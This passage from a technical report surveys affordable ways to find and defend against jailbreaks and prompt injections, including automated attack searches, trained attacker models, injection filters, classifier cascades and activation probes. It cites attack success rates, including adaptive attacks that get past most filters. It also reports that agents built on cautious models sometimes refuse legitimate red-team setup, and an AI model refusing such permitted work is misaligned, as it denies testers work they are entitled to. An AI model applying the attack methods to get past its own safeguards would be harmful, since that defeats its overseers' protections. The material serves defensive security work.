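where r is the correct answer, u the answer the attacker wants, x̂ the injected input and x the clean one. Suppose that an injection lowers the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 5% and raises the attacker's from 0.1% to 60%. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO gives this example a weight of 0.50 at the start of training, and the new loss gives it 0.71. An example in which the injection has no effect keeps a weight of 0.50. Training therefore concentrates on the injections that actually work. With attacks from the same search, this loss reduced ASR by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO, and a team can use it without running any search.

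*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of automated attacks that Google DeepMind runs continually against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attacks adapt to each version, and the company uses the resulting injections in further fine-tuning. A small team follows the same cycle but does not run it continually.

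Chen and colleagues tested two Gemini models alongside their own trained version of Llama-3.3-70B. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate was 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.9% for the Llama model. On SEP, where the injections are unrelated questions and small tasks, the rates were 76.9%, 74.6% and 4.0% respectively. Google's services may include defences outside the model, so the test doesn't compare training methods directly. The results suggest that a low-cost method can match a large laboratory's model on a fixed benchmark, but they don't show how the models compare against an attacker who adapts.

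A small team can also reuse the results of the expensive searches. *SecPO* released its optimised injections, and training on them lowered ASR by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5 in its tests without any new search. *SecPO*, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD also released their trained models. Starting with one of these may be the cheapest option for a team that hasn't yet chosen a model, but attackers can download the same model and practise on it.

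## Automated search for new attacks on a small budget

An automated search uses earlier results to choose its next test, while a fixed script runs the same tests whatever the results. Suppose a team can run 1,000 tests and has ten types of attack. Nine types work 1% of the time and one works 30% of the time. A script that runs 100 tests of each type finds about 39 working attacks. A search that runs 20 tests of each type, then spends the other 800 on the most successful type, finds about 248. But only about two of those come from the nine less successful types, compared with nine for the script. A search therefore needs some way to keep testing types that have produced few working attacks so far.

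### Keeping the best attack of each kind

One solution is to reserve a place for every kind of attack. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, sorted attacks by risk, such as fraud, and by style, such as role-play. Ten risks and ten styles gave them a grid of 100 cells, which they called an archive. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for its combination of risk and style. After filling the archive with simple starting prompts, the program repeats five steps:

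1. It picks a prompt from the archive at random, and a different cell to improve. Cells with weak prompts come up more often.
2. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and then its style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. If the new answer is more unsafe, the new prompt replaces the old one.

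The scores in the archive below are invented. Each is a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer to the cell's prompt is unsafe.

| | Role-play | Misspellings | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Privacy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Violence | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

This search is more likely to choose a weak cell, such as privacy with misspellings, and might rewrite the fraud prompt that scored 0.9 to fit it. If the new prompt scores 0.5 and wins the comparison, the search stores it in that cell and can later use it as a starting point for other prompts. A search for the highest score would instead keep refining the fraud prompt.

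After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the cells in the archive held a prompt that worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. This share of cells can't be compared with a success rate per attempt. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried writing each prompt from scratch, and reworking each cell's prompt without borrowing from other cells. Both did worse, which suggests that an attack found for one risk is a useful starting point for another.

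The same search can test agents. In *T-MAP* (2026), each cell stores the best prompt and the sequence of tool calls it led to, and the judge assesses whether those calls did the harm the attacker wanted. Each test therefore requires a full run of the agent. An AgentDojo case cost about six cents in 2024. At that price, 2,000 runs would cost around $110, excluding the mutator and the judge.

### Combining known tactics

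*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) takes its tactics from real conversations with chatbots, whereas an archive starts with categories that someone has to think of. The researchers collected conversations that a moderation filter had flagged and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly trained model. GPT-4 then listed the tactics in each prompt, producing 105,438 tactics, or 5,688 after grouping those with similar definitions.

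To make a new attack, the program picks a harmful request and some tactics at random, and a language model combines them into one prompt. One filter removes off-topic prompts, and another removes harmless ones. In a test on Vicuna-7B, the two filters together cut the average number of queries per working attack from 3.64 to 2.46.

Random choice makes no use of earlier successes. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced random choice with a learned rule. They used 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possibilities. Most of their tests used only one tactic, which still gives about 672 million.

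In each trial, the program draws 500 combinations at random. A very small neural network, with about 2,200 weights, reads a numerical summary of each one and predicts how likely it is to work. The program then draws a score for each combination from a bell curve:

r̂ ~ N(μ, σ²), with σ² = λ gᵀU⁻¹g.

Here μ is the network's prediction and σ measures its uncertainty. The vector g describes how the prediction depends on the network's weights, and U adds up the same information for all combinations tried so far. This makes σ large for combinations unlike any the program has tried. The combination with the highest score goes to the attacker model, which writes the prompt. The target answers, a judge labels the answer, and the network learns from the result. A combination that has worked once can't be used again.

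Suppose combination A has a prediction of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while combination B has 0.4 and 0.3. B gets the higher score about a quarter of the time, so the search still tries it occasionally. λ controls how much the search explores. If a lower λ cut both uncertainties to a tenth, B would almost never get the higher score.

Zymet and colleagues compared random choice with an exploring setting (high λ) and a focused one (low λ), running 10,000 trials of each. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), followed by the number of different harmful requests among the successful attacks.

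| Target | Random choice | Exploring | Focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2%; 2,408 | 36.3%; 3,021 | 56.7%; 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8%; 864 | 15.5%; 1,321 | 45.0%; 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3%; 1,763 | 24.7%; 2,240 | 55.8%; 1,900 |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reported that the method more than doubled the success rate of random choice, but that is true only of the focused setting. The exploring setting may be better for a team collecting training data, since it found the greatest variety of requests on all three models.

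A rule learned on one model also helps on another. After training on Mistral-7B, the focused version succeeded 25.4% of the time against Llama-3-70B without further learning. That is almost three times the success rate of choosing at random, so a team could learn the rule on a small model before testing a large one.

### Training the attacker

In these designs, the model that writes the attacks stays the same. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) instead trained the attacker, a Qwen3-8B model. For each type of bad behaviour, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a list of questions for the judge. Combining the examples and disguises gave 36,220 training prompts.

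For each of these prompts, Qwen3-8B writes five attacks. An attack scores 1 if it works, 0 if it fails and −0.2 if its format is wrong. Training makes attacks that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If one attack works and four fail, the average is 0.2, so the successful one is 0.8 above it and the others are 0.2 below. If all five score 0, none is above or below the average, so the model has nothing to learn from. PISmith had the same difficulty against the models trained with RAISED.

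The attacker's success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the kinds of behaviour used in training, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new kinds. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new kinds. Part of the gap between familiar and new kinds may come from the scoring, because a judge model assessed the familiar kinds and fixed detection rules assessed the new ones.

The training ran on 16 H100s for about 15 hours per pass through the data. At $2 per GPU-hour, one pass costs about $480, and the three passes that worked best on familiar behaviour cost about $1,440. A small team would probably do better to use the untrained model and make more attempts. At the success rates for new behaviour, the team would need only 1.4 times as many attempts to find the same number of working attacks.

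*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also begins with an untrained attacker, Google's Gemma 3 27B. The attacker writes thousands of prompts from a plain description of a category of harm, and the target answers each one five times. A prompt counts as a success only if a judge labels all five answers unsafe. Using the same number of tokens, writing many prompts at once found working attacks for more requests than two methods that repeatedly revise a prompt.

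They then train the attacker with DPO, using successful prompts as the preferred outputs and prompts that got at least two safe responses as the rejected ones. Against Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average attack success rate from 21.1% to 56.2%. The attacker also improved on categories it had not trained on, but with more than 3,000 pairs per category it began to overfit and that improvement shrank.

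### Why searches become narrow

A search rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second kind of attack. The WildTeaming paper tested whether a method could find one, two, three, four or five different attacks on the same request within 30 tries, then averaged the five success rates. A method that always finds exactly one attack scores 20%. On Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming scored 88.1% and PAIR, which has a model keep revising its prompt, scored 59.5%. AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from human-written jailbreaks, scored 19.4%, although it found at least one attack for 89.3% of requests. The three methods seemed similar when judged by the usual attack success rate (ASR).

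Training an attacker can have the same effect. When Hu and colleagues trained theirs on a random selection of successful prompts, its ASR more than doubled, but its successes covered fewer distinct topics, falling from an average of 196 to 182. They then selected the same number of training pairs from a larger pool, removing prompts that resembled each other. The average number of topics rose to 346, and ASR was still 52.5%. This remedy suits a small team because comparing prompts for similarity costs very little.

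Researchers can also broaden a search without training the attacker. Hu and colleagues had their attacker write half of its prompts as usual. For each of the rest, they showed it a successful prompt and asked for one on a different topic. The number of topics rose from 196 to 225, but the attack success rate fell from 21.1% to 16.3%. Zymet and colleagues gave their attacker three tactics at a time instead of one. In the focused setting on Llama-3.3-70B, successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but the number of different requests among them rose from 1,900 to 2,725.

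Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. One run produced more varied attacks and did better on new kinds of behaviour, but another collapsed and produced a very poor attacker. They could not explain the failure because they lacked the computing power to investigate it. A team that has the budget for only one or two training runs should probably avoid adding this reward.

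None of these remedies guarantees that a search covers everything important. An archive has no cell for a risk its designers left out, and a collection of tactics contains only what users have already tried. A team still has to decide which risks matter for its own service.

### Tools and the agents that run them

A team doesn't need to write all of this software itself. Nvidia's open tool garak has probes, which send known attacks to a model, and detectors, which each check the answers for a particular kind of bad behaviour. A basic run is therefore closer to a fixed script than to a search. Microsoft's open toolkit PyRIT has components for rewriting prompts, holding longer conversations with the target and scoring the answers. Zymet and colleagues built their test software on PyRIT. Promptfoo lets a team describe its tests in a configuration file.

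These tools automate sending, recording and scoring, but someone has to choose the tests and check that the scores make sense. Padmakumar and colleagues used garak's detectors to assess new kinds of behaviour and found several mistakes. Many of the detectors search for fixed patterns. The one for malicious code missed some Python code and didn't check for certain other languages. In other cases, the description given to the attacker no longer matched what the detector looked for, so no attack could succeed. A success rate of 0% may therefore mean that the test is broken.

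Since 2026, agents have begun to operate such tools. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from the security company Dreadnode. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods. It then runs the tests and writes a report.

In their demonstration, the agent tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 68 harmful goals, running 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours. The company reports an attack success rate of 85%, which counts all 573 findings the agent recorded. However, only 401 attacks (59.5%) produced full jailbreaks and 20 produced partial ones. The judge classed the other 253 as refusals. At least 152 of the findings must therefore be refusals, so 59.5% is a better estimate of how often the attacks worked.

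All these numbers, and the claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, come from the company that makes it. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally compared the agent's choices with those of human experts, and that a full assessment would take days. The same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi, wrote the attacks and judged the answers, so its judgments may have the same blind spots as its attacks. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that agents built on more cautious models sometimes refuse to set up legitimate tests. Teams using such an agent should check that it tested the most sensitive categories.

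### From findings to training data

A team needs to check its list of working attacks before training on it, because some entries will be mistakes by the judge, even under a strict rule. Human reviewers checked 140 prompts that had passed Hu and colleagues' requirement of five unsafe answers out of five, and found no harmful answer for 22 of them. Training a model to refuse such prompts may increase over-refusal without fixing any real weakness. Checking the 573 findings from the Dreadnode run at two minutes each would take one person about 19 hours, more than six times as long as the run itself.

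The next step is to remove near-duplicates. Hu and colleagues split each prompt into pairs of neighbouring tokens and compare the two sets of pairs:

similarity = |B(x) ∩ B(y)| / |B(x) ∪ B(y)|,

where B(x) and B(y) are the sets for prompts x and y. "Please tell me a story" and "Please tell me a joke" have three pairs in common out of five different ones, if each word is one token. Their similarity is 0.6. The limit for a new prompt was one third, so the second would count as a duplicate.

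This rule misses prompts that express the same idea in different words. To catch these in the attacker's training data, Hu and colleagues represented each prompt as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then removed one of the two most similar prompts and repeated this until the set was small enough. A team can use the same procedure on the data for its defence.

To limit over-refusal, the set also needs harmless prompts that look like attacks. WildJailbreak, the training set that came out of WildTeaming, has 262,000 prompts with answers, divided into four kinds:

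| | Plain wording | Worded like a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A direct request for something dangerous | The same request, disguised with several tactics |
| Harmless | A safe question that resembles a dangerous one | A safe request inside an elaborate story or set of rules |

A team can produce the harmless prompts by running its attack-writing software on safe requests. The team can then fine-tune the model as it would on scripted attacks, leaving some attack types out of training for use in the next test.

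### What retraining achieved

Tests of retrained models are much rarer than tests of attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on prompts from their archive made models more resistant to unseen attacks and to further rounds of the same search, without reducing general ability or helpfulness. WildTeaming compares many models trained on different parts of WildJailbreak and reports that all four kinds of data were necessary for a good balance between safety and over-refusal. Training on either plain or disguised harmful requests helped against the other kind, but training on both worked best.

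In the WildTeaming experiments, adding more safety data led to gradual improvement, with no loss of general ability on over 15 tests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their gain from the first 2,000 pairs. One possible reason is that the WildTeaming researchers mixed their safety data into the data that taught the model to follow instructions, whereas Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues retrained finished chat models. A small team usually has to retrain a finished model too, so its gains will probably level off early.

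Hu and colleagues give the clearest figures for repeated rounds of attack and fine-tuning. In each round, they collected successful prompts, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse them and searched again. They tested the hardened model with their untrained attacker and with one retrained against it.

| Rounds of hardening | ASR, untrained attacker | ASR, retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1% | 48.4% |
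| 1 | 17.5% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 39.4% |

After two rounds, ASR had fallen by about a third for the untrained attacker but by less than a fifth for the retrained one. A team that kept testing with the untrained attacker would therefore overestimate how much its model had improved. The retrained attacker still succeeded with two out of five prompts, so quickly eliminating the problem seems unlikely. Hu and colleagues report no over-refusal rates for these rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

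Neither Zymet and colleagues nor Padmakumar and colleagues retrained the models they attacked. Their searches find more working attacks, but nobody has yet shown that training a model on those attacks makes it safer than training it on the same number of attacks from a random search.

### The price of a round

The table compares the sizes of the searches. Its dollar figures assume $1.50 an hour for Zymet and colleagues' accelerators, whose type they don't name, and $2 an hour for an H100.

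| Search | One run | Computation or price |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 2,000 rounds to fill 100 cells | At least 10,000 model calls, assuming two judge calls per comparison |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | 10,000 trials | 70–120 GPU hours, about $105–180 |
| Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker | One pass of training | 240 GPU hours, about $480 |
| Jailbreak-Zero, untrained attacker | 20,000 prompts for each of 14 categories | 280,000 prompts and 1.4 million answers to judge |
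| Dreadnode's agent | 674 attacks | 7,727 trials in about three hours; no price given |

For data collection, the price per working attack is more useful than the price per run. Against Llama-3-70B, 10,000 trials took 100 to 120 GPU hours with the learned rule and about as long with random choice. That works out to 3 or 4 cents per working attack with the focused setting, 10 to 12 cents with the exploring setting, and 17 to 21 cents with random choice.

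Fine-tuning after the search costs much less than the search itself. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues spent about $3 on a run for a model with seven or eight billion weights, so two full rounds with Adaptive Instruction Composition would cost roughly $215 to $370, plus evaluation and staff time. A team can spend less by searching only the categories relevant to its service. With three categories and 2,000 prompts in each, the Jailbreak-Zero procedure would need 30,000 answers instead of 1.4 million.

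## Protection without retraining the model

A team that can't retrain its model can still protect it with prompts, filters and limits on an agent's actions. These measures can also stop some of the attacks that get past a retrained model. Teams pay most of the cost per request rather than in a single training run, so it grows with the number of users.

### Repeating the task and marking untrusted text

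Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each piece of untrusted text. In the dentist example, the agent reads the question, then the reviews with the hidden instruction, then the question again, so the last instruction it reads is the user's. The only ongoing overhead is the extra text. A 50-token request repeated after eight tool results adds 400 tokens to the conversation, although the model may have to process the earlier copies again at each step.

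Spotlighting marks the untrusted text instead. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that puts each tool result between the symbols « and » and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. This adds only a few tokens, but the model is also told to ignore legitimate instructions, such as the landlord's notice about the rent.

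The table shows how both measures performed on AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Dhouib and colleagues tested Gemma-4-12B for comparison with RAISED, their training method.

| Model | Defence | Utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 81.4% | 46.7% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o | Sandwiching | 82.5% | 68.3% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | Spotlighting | 77.3% | 55.9% | 32.1% |
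| Gemma | None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemma | Sandwiching | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% |
| Gemma | Spotlighting | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% |

Sandwiching halved the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-4o but lowered it only from 39.5% to 34.1% on Gemma. On AgentDyn, Gemma's ASR was slightly higher with sandwiching (56.1%) than without it (53.4%). Nemotron benefited more, and its ASR on InjecAgent's plain injections fell from 26.7% to 7.0%. Because results vary between models, a team has to test these measures on its own model, which is quick to do.

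Tests of a defense should include ordinary tasks. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, barely changed Gemma's utility on AgentDojo, but it cut Gemma's score on BFCL, another tool-use benchmark, from 57.0 to 33.0 with no attack present. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, it lowered Nemotron's score from 21.3 to 12.9. This may be because the model mistakes the repeated request for a new one and starts again.

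### Optimized defensive prompts

Robust prompt optimization (RPO) and prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) are jailbreak defences that use a model's gradients to automatically search for a fixed string that steers the model away from harmful answers. Developers then add this string to every prompt. The search needs access to some model's weights, but anyone can paste the finished string into a prompt for a rented model. After the search, the only cost is for the extra text in each request.

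*MIXAT* tested both on Llama-3-8B, using strings that the methods' developers had published and a PAT string that the MixAT team optimised afresh.

| Defence | ASR, plain requests | ASR, human-written jailbreaks | ASR, GCG | At-least-one ASR | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 82.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 60.8% |
| RPO, published | 17.5% | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 97.6% | 54.6% |
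| PAT, published | 5.0% | 60.0% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 56.5% |
| PAT, new string | 7.5% | 72.5% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 79.2% | 57.4% |

RPO helped against plain requests and some automated attacks that reword the request. But human-written jailbreaks and GCG succeeded more often with the RPO string than without it. PAT lowered the ASR for every attack in the table, though most of the requests still succeeded with at least one attack, compared with 25% after MixAT training. The model answered more of XSTest's safe questions with PAT than after MixAT training, which reduced compliance to 40%.

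The defence string lowered MMLU scores more than retraining did (the MixAT model scored 59.1%), even though it leaves the weights unchanged. The string is part of the input for every question, including those unrelated to safety, so a team should run its usual quality tests with the string in place.

### Pointing out what a prompt asks for

Many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with a long story or a set of rules. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) trains a small encoder to find the request inside. The encoder gives each word a probability of belonging to the user's real request and keeps the words that score above 0.5. *SecurityLingua* adds these words to the system prompt and leaves the user's message unchanged. If a user hides a request in a detective story, the system prompt might then state that the user wants a plan for selling illegal goods online. The model can then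 answer or refuse.

The training data consisted of about 221,000 prompts and their shortened versions. More than half of the prompts were harmless. The encoder adds 25 milliseconds on one A100 and an average of 32 tokens per request.

Li and colleagues compared this with several older defences. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as a string of random symbols. SmoothLLM and Erase-and-check both test many altered copies of each prompt. Intention analysis has the main model examine the request before answering. The last is a small classifier that rejects suspected jailbreaks outright. The ASRs below are averages over four attacks on three models, and the last two columns show GPT-4's results on four ordinary benchmarks.

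| Defence | Average ASR | Harmless questions refused | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | – | 69.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 21% | 8.3% | 69.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 4.1% | 58.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 4% | 3.8% | 69.3% |
| Intention analysis | 10% | 0% | 71.1% |
| Small classifier | 6% | 2.1% | 68.6% |
| SecurityLingua | 1% | 0% | 72.0% |

Checking many copies of a prompt takes a lot of extra computation. Even with the copies run in parallel, SmoothLLM added 500 milliseconds and about 4,260 tokens per request, and Erase-and-check added 880 milliseconds and about 9,000 tokens. The perplexity filter is simpler but blocked 18.6% of the school mathematics problems in the test, perhaps because they don't look like ordinary prose.

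SecurityLingua's 1% is less impressive than it looks. The method was tested on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, and in four of the twelve pairings of model and attack, the attack never worked even without a defence. The attacks were standard ones from JailbreakBench and weren't designed to mislead the encoder. Like consistency training, the method depends on the main model refusing once it sees the plain request, so it would do little for a model like Zephyr-7B.

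### Detecting and removing injections

For agents, a filter can check untrusted text before the model reads it. Meta's PromptGuard 2 is a classifier that estimates the probability that a piece of text is an attack. If the probability is above a threshold, the software blocks the text. The version that Wang and colleagues used has 86 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the small chat models in this report, so each check takes very little compute.

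On Gemma, PromptGuard 2 stopped more AgentDojo attacks than either prompt measure, with an ASR of 16.1%, but utility under attack dropped to 42.9%. The filter probably blocked the useful part of each tool result along with the injection. False alarms can't explain the drop, since Gemma completed as many tasks with the filter as without it when there was no attack. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent's work could exploit this.

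PromptGuard 2 also seems to rely heavily on familiar wording. InjecAgent has a plain version of each injection and a version that opens with a conspicuous order to ignore all previous instructions. On GPT-4o, the filter reduced ASR from 38.6% to 0.1% for the version with the order, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% for the plain one. Dhouib and colleagues found nearly the same contrast on Nemotron.

DataFilter, which Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, deletes the injection and passes on the rest. It is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that receives the user's request u and the untrusted text x, and writes out a cleaned copy of the text. The training loss is

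−log P(x_clean | u, x),

where x_clean is the text without the injection.

The team built the training data from about 19,000 public examples, each containing an instruction and some data. They inserted an instruction from another example into the data and used the original data as the target. A quarter of the final set had no injection, which taught the filter to copy harmless text unchanged. Early versions of the filter sometimes deleted an injection and then invented an ending for the text. The team corrected this by cutting some texts short and training the filter to stop where the clean text stopped. Training took 300 steps of 32 examples each, or about 9,600 examples, on two 80-gigabyte accelerators.

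The filter needs the user's request as input because some instructions in the data are harmless. An earlier version that received only the untrusted text reduced ASR on AgentDojo to zero, but it did so by deleting every instruction, including items on the user's to-do list.

The next table compares DataFilter with PromptGuard 2, DataSentinel and PromptArmor on GPT-4o. DataSentinel prompts a deliberately vulnerable model to repeat a code after reading the text, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. PromptArmor prompts a large model, here GPT-4.1, to quote any injection it finds, then deletes the matching words.

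| Filter | AgentDojo utility | Utility under attack | AgentDojo ASR | InjecAgent ASR, plain injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 46.7% | 42.2% | 34.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 71.1% | 35.7% | 25.9% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 36.6% | 45.1% | 36.7% | 34.8% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 67.1% | 2.5% | 11.2% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 72.5% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

DataFilter stopped nearly all the attacks and lowered ordinary utility by two points. It is the most promising of these filters for a team that rents its model, especially since the trained filter is free to download. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild PromptArmor because its developers hadn't released their code, so its result may depend on the wording of its prompt.

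The running cost is also low. Using published prices and speeds, Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to an average AgentDojo task. For GPT-4o, this is a 1% increase in cost and a 17.5% increase in time. The filter runs again whenever new untrusted text arrives, so it costs more to use with an agent that reads many web pages.

DataFilter takes some work to install. Tool results often arrive in a structured format such as JSON, and a filter that rewrites the whole result can break the format. The team's software therefore filters each entry separately and then reassembles the structure. DataFilter also performs poorly when the user's prompt is very long, so developers have to extract the actual request and pass that to the filter instead of the full prompt.

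An attacker who adapts to DataFilter can still usually get past it. Injections that the researchers wrote by hand to deceive the filter succeeded at most 1% of the time, but an automated attacker with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 83% of AgentDojo tests. The same kind of attacker had success rates of 93% against PromptArmor, 94% against PromptGuard 2, 95% against sandwiching and 99% against spotlighting. Some of the injections that got past DataFilter were worded as a necessary step in the user's task.

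### Updating a filter after an attack

A filter will miss some new attacks, but a team can update it without touching the main model. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how much a filter can learn from a single example of a new kind of jailbreak. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The team notices a jailbreak that worked.
2. A language model writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack.
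3. The team fine-tunes an input filter on these prompts and on ordinary conversations. The study used Llama Guard 2, which has eight billion weights.
4. The team adjusts the filter's threshold so that it rejects about as many ordinary prompts as before.

Peng and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with six kinds of jailbreak. After the filter had seen one example of each kind, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions that the filter hadn't seen. Training on the full set of generated prompts brought the average ASR to about 1.3%, compared with 12% when the researchers only repeated the one observed example.

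They also tested a much cheaper filter, in which a language model writes text-matching rules and ordinary software applies them. The rules cost almost nothing per request and reduced the attack success rate more than 15-fold on attacks of the same kind, but they worked much less well on altered versions of those attacks. A small team could use them as a stopgap on the day it discovers an attack, while it prepares training data for a proper update.

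The measured rise in refusals was small, but the true rise is probably larger. The ordinary conversations used for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the fine-tuned filter. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the updated filter would work against someone probing it for weaknesses.

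Noticing the first attack is the harder problem in practice. The study assumes that the team can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for example by checking its logs. A service with little traffic may see few attacks to learn from, and someone has to be available to act on them. Responding after an attack also makes sense only if a single harmful answer does limited damage.

### Small classifiers and activation probes

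A filter with eight billion weights can cost about as much to run as a small chat model, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to check every request. *CT0* (2026) tests a small classifier that takes about 8 milliseconds per request. On prompts from WildJailbreak, it caught 88.9% of the disguised harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it caught 95.5% but wrongly flagged 16.2%.

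Even the lower of these false-alarm rates would be a problem if it applied to ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 requests are harmful. The classifier would catch about 89 of them and wrongly flag about 6,700 harmless ones, or about 75 for every harmful request it caught. The true number of false alarms would probably be much lower, because WildJailbreak's harmless prompts were designed to resemble attacks. The 6.7% rate is also imprecise, because it represents 14 false alarms among only 210 prompts.

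One response is a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only doubtful cases to a larger model. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share p of requests goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + p·c₂.

In *CT0*, the cascade sent about 34% of requests to a larger model. It caught 94.4% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 14.8%, hardly better than the small classifier with its lower threshold. A team should therefore try adjusting the threshold before paying for a second model.

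Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a more successful cascade from Anthropic, which protects against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's previous system had separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's answer. The new one reads them together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. People paid to find jailbreaks found serious weaknesses about half as often per query, but the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

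Running two classifiers in sequence reduced that cost. The first costs about a third as much as the second and passes roughly 10% of traffic on to it, so the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second on everything. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper.

The largest saving came from activation probes, which use numbers that the main model has already calculated. While the model processes a conversation, a probe takes the hidden state h at each token and computes

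p = σ(w · h + b),

where p is the estimated probability that the conversation is harmful, σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and w and b are learned. For a model whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, a probe that reads one layer has only 4,097 numbers to learn, and its running cost is negligible.

A probe that scored each token separately would often react to a single unusual word. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the value inside σ over a run of neighbouring tokens during training. If one token in a run of 16 scores 8 and the others score −2, the average is about −1.4. That gives a probability of 20%, whereas the high-scoring token alone would give over 99.9%.

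The final system checks every conversation with a probe, then checks suspicious ones with a probe and a classifier together. It requires about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier that reads prompt and answer together. Anthropic had reported that the previous system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model; if so, the new one adds roughly 1%. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous one. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

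A small team is unlikely to match these figures. Ordinary users rarely ask about such weapons, so false alarms are easier to keep low than with a filter covering every kind of harm. Anthropic also had its own models to build on and could pay people to attack each version. But any team that runs an open model can use the basic design, since fitting a linear probe takes little computation once the team has labelled conversations. A team that rents its model has to use an external classifier instead.

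*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used a similar cascade to find conversations where a lot is at stake. The cascade performed about as well as a model with 70 billion weights reading every conversation, and used a fraction of the compute. However, the probes were too sensitive to particular words. In one example, removing the word "emergency" changed the verdict from high stakes to low. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several other studies in which probes worked well as a first check before a larger classifier, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's models.

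### Limits on what an agent can do

A team can also assume that some injections will succeed and plan for them by limiting the damage a fooled agent can do. The model itself remains as easy to fool.

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its work requires. An agent that looks up reviews of dentists doesn't need a booking tool. Ordinary software can enforce this at almost no cost per request, however the injection is worded. Dhouib and colleagues say that even a model trained with RAISED still needs such limits.

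Tool Filter, which Wang and colleagues also tested, applies the idea to each task separately. The agent chooses the tools it expects to need before it reads any untrusted text, and can't use any others afterwards. Choosing them takes the model some extra work at the start. On GPT-4o, Tool Filter reduced AgentDojo ASR from 42.2% to 6.9%, but utility without an attack fell from 81.4% to 68.0%. An agent can't always predict which tools it will need, and it gets stuck if a tool result calls for one it didn't choose.

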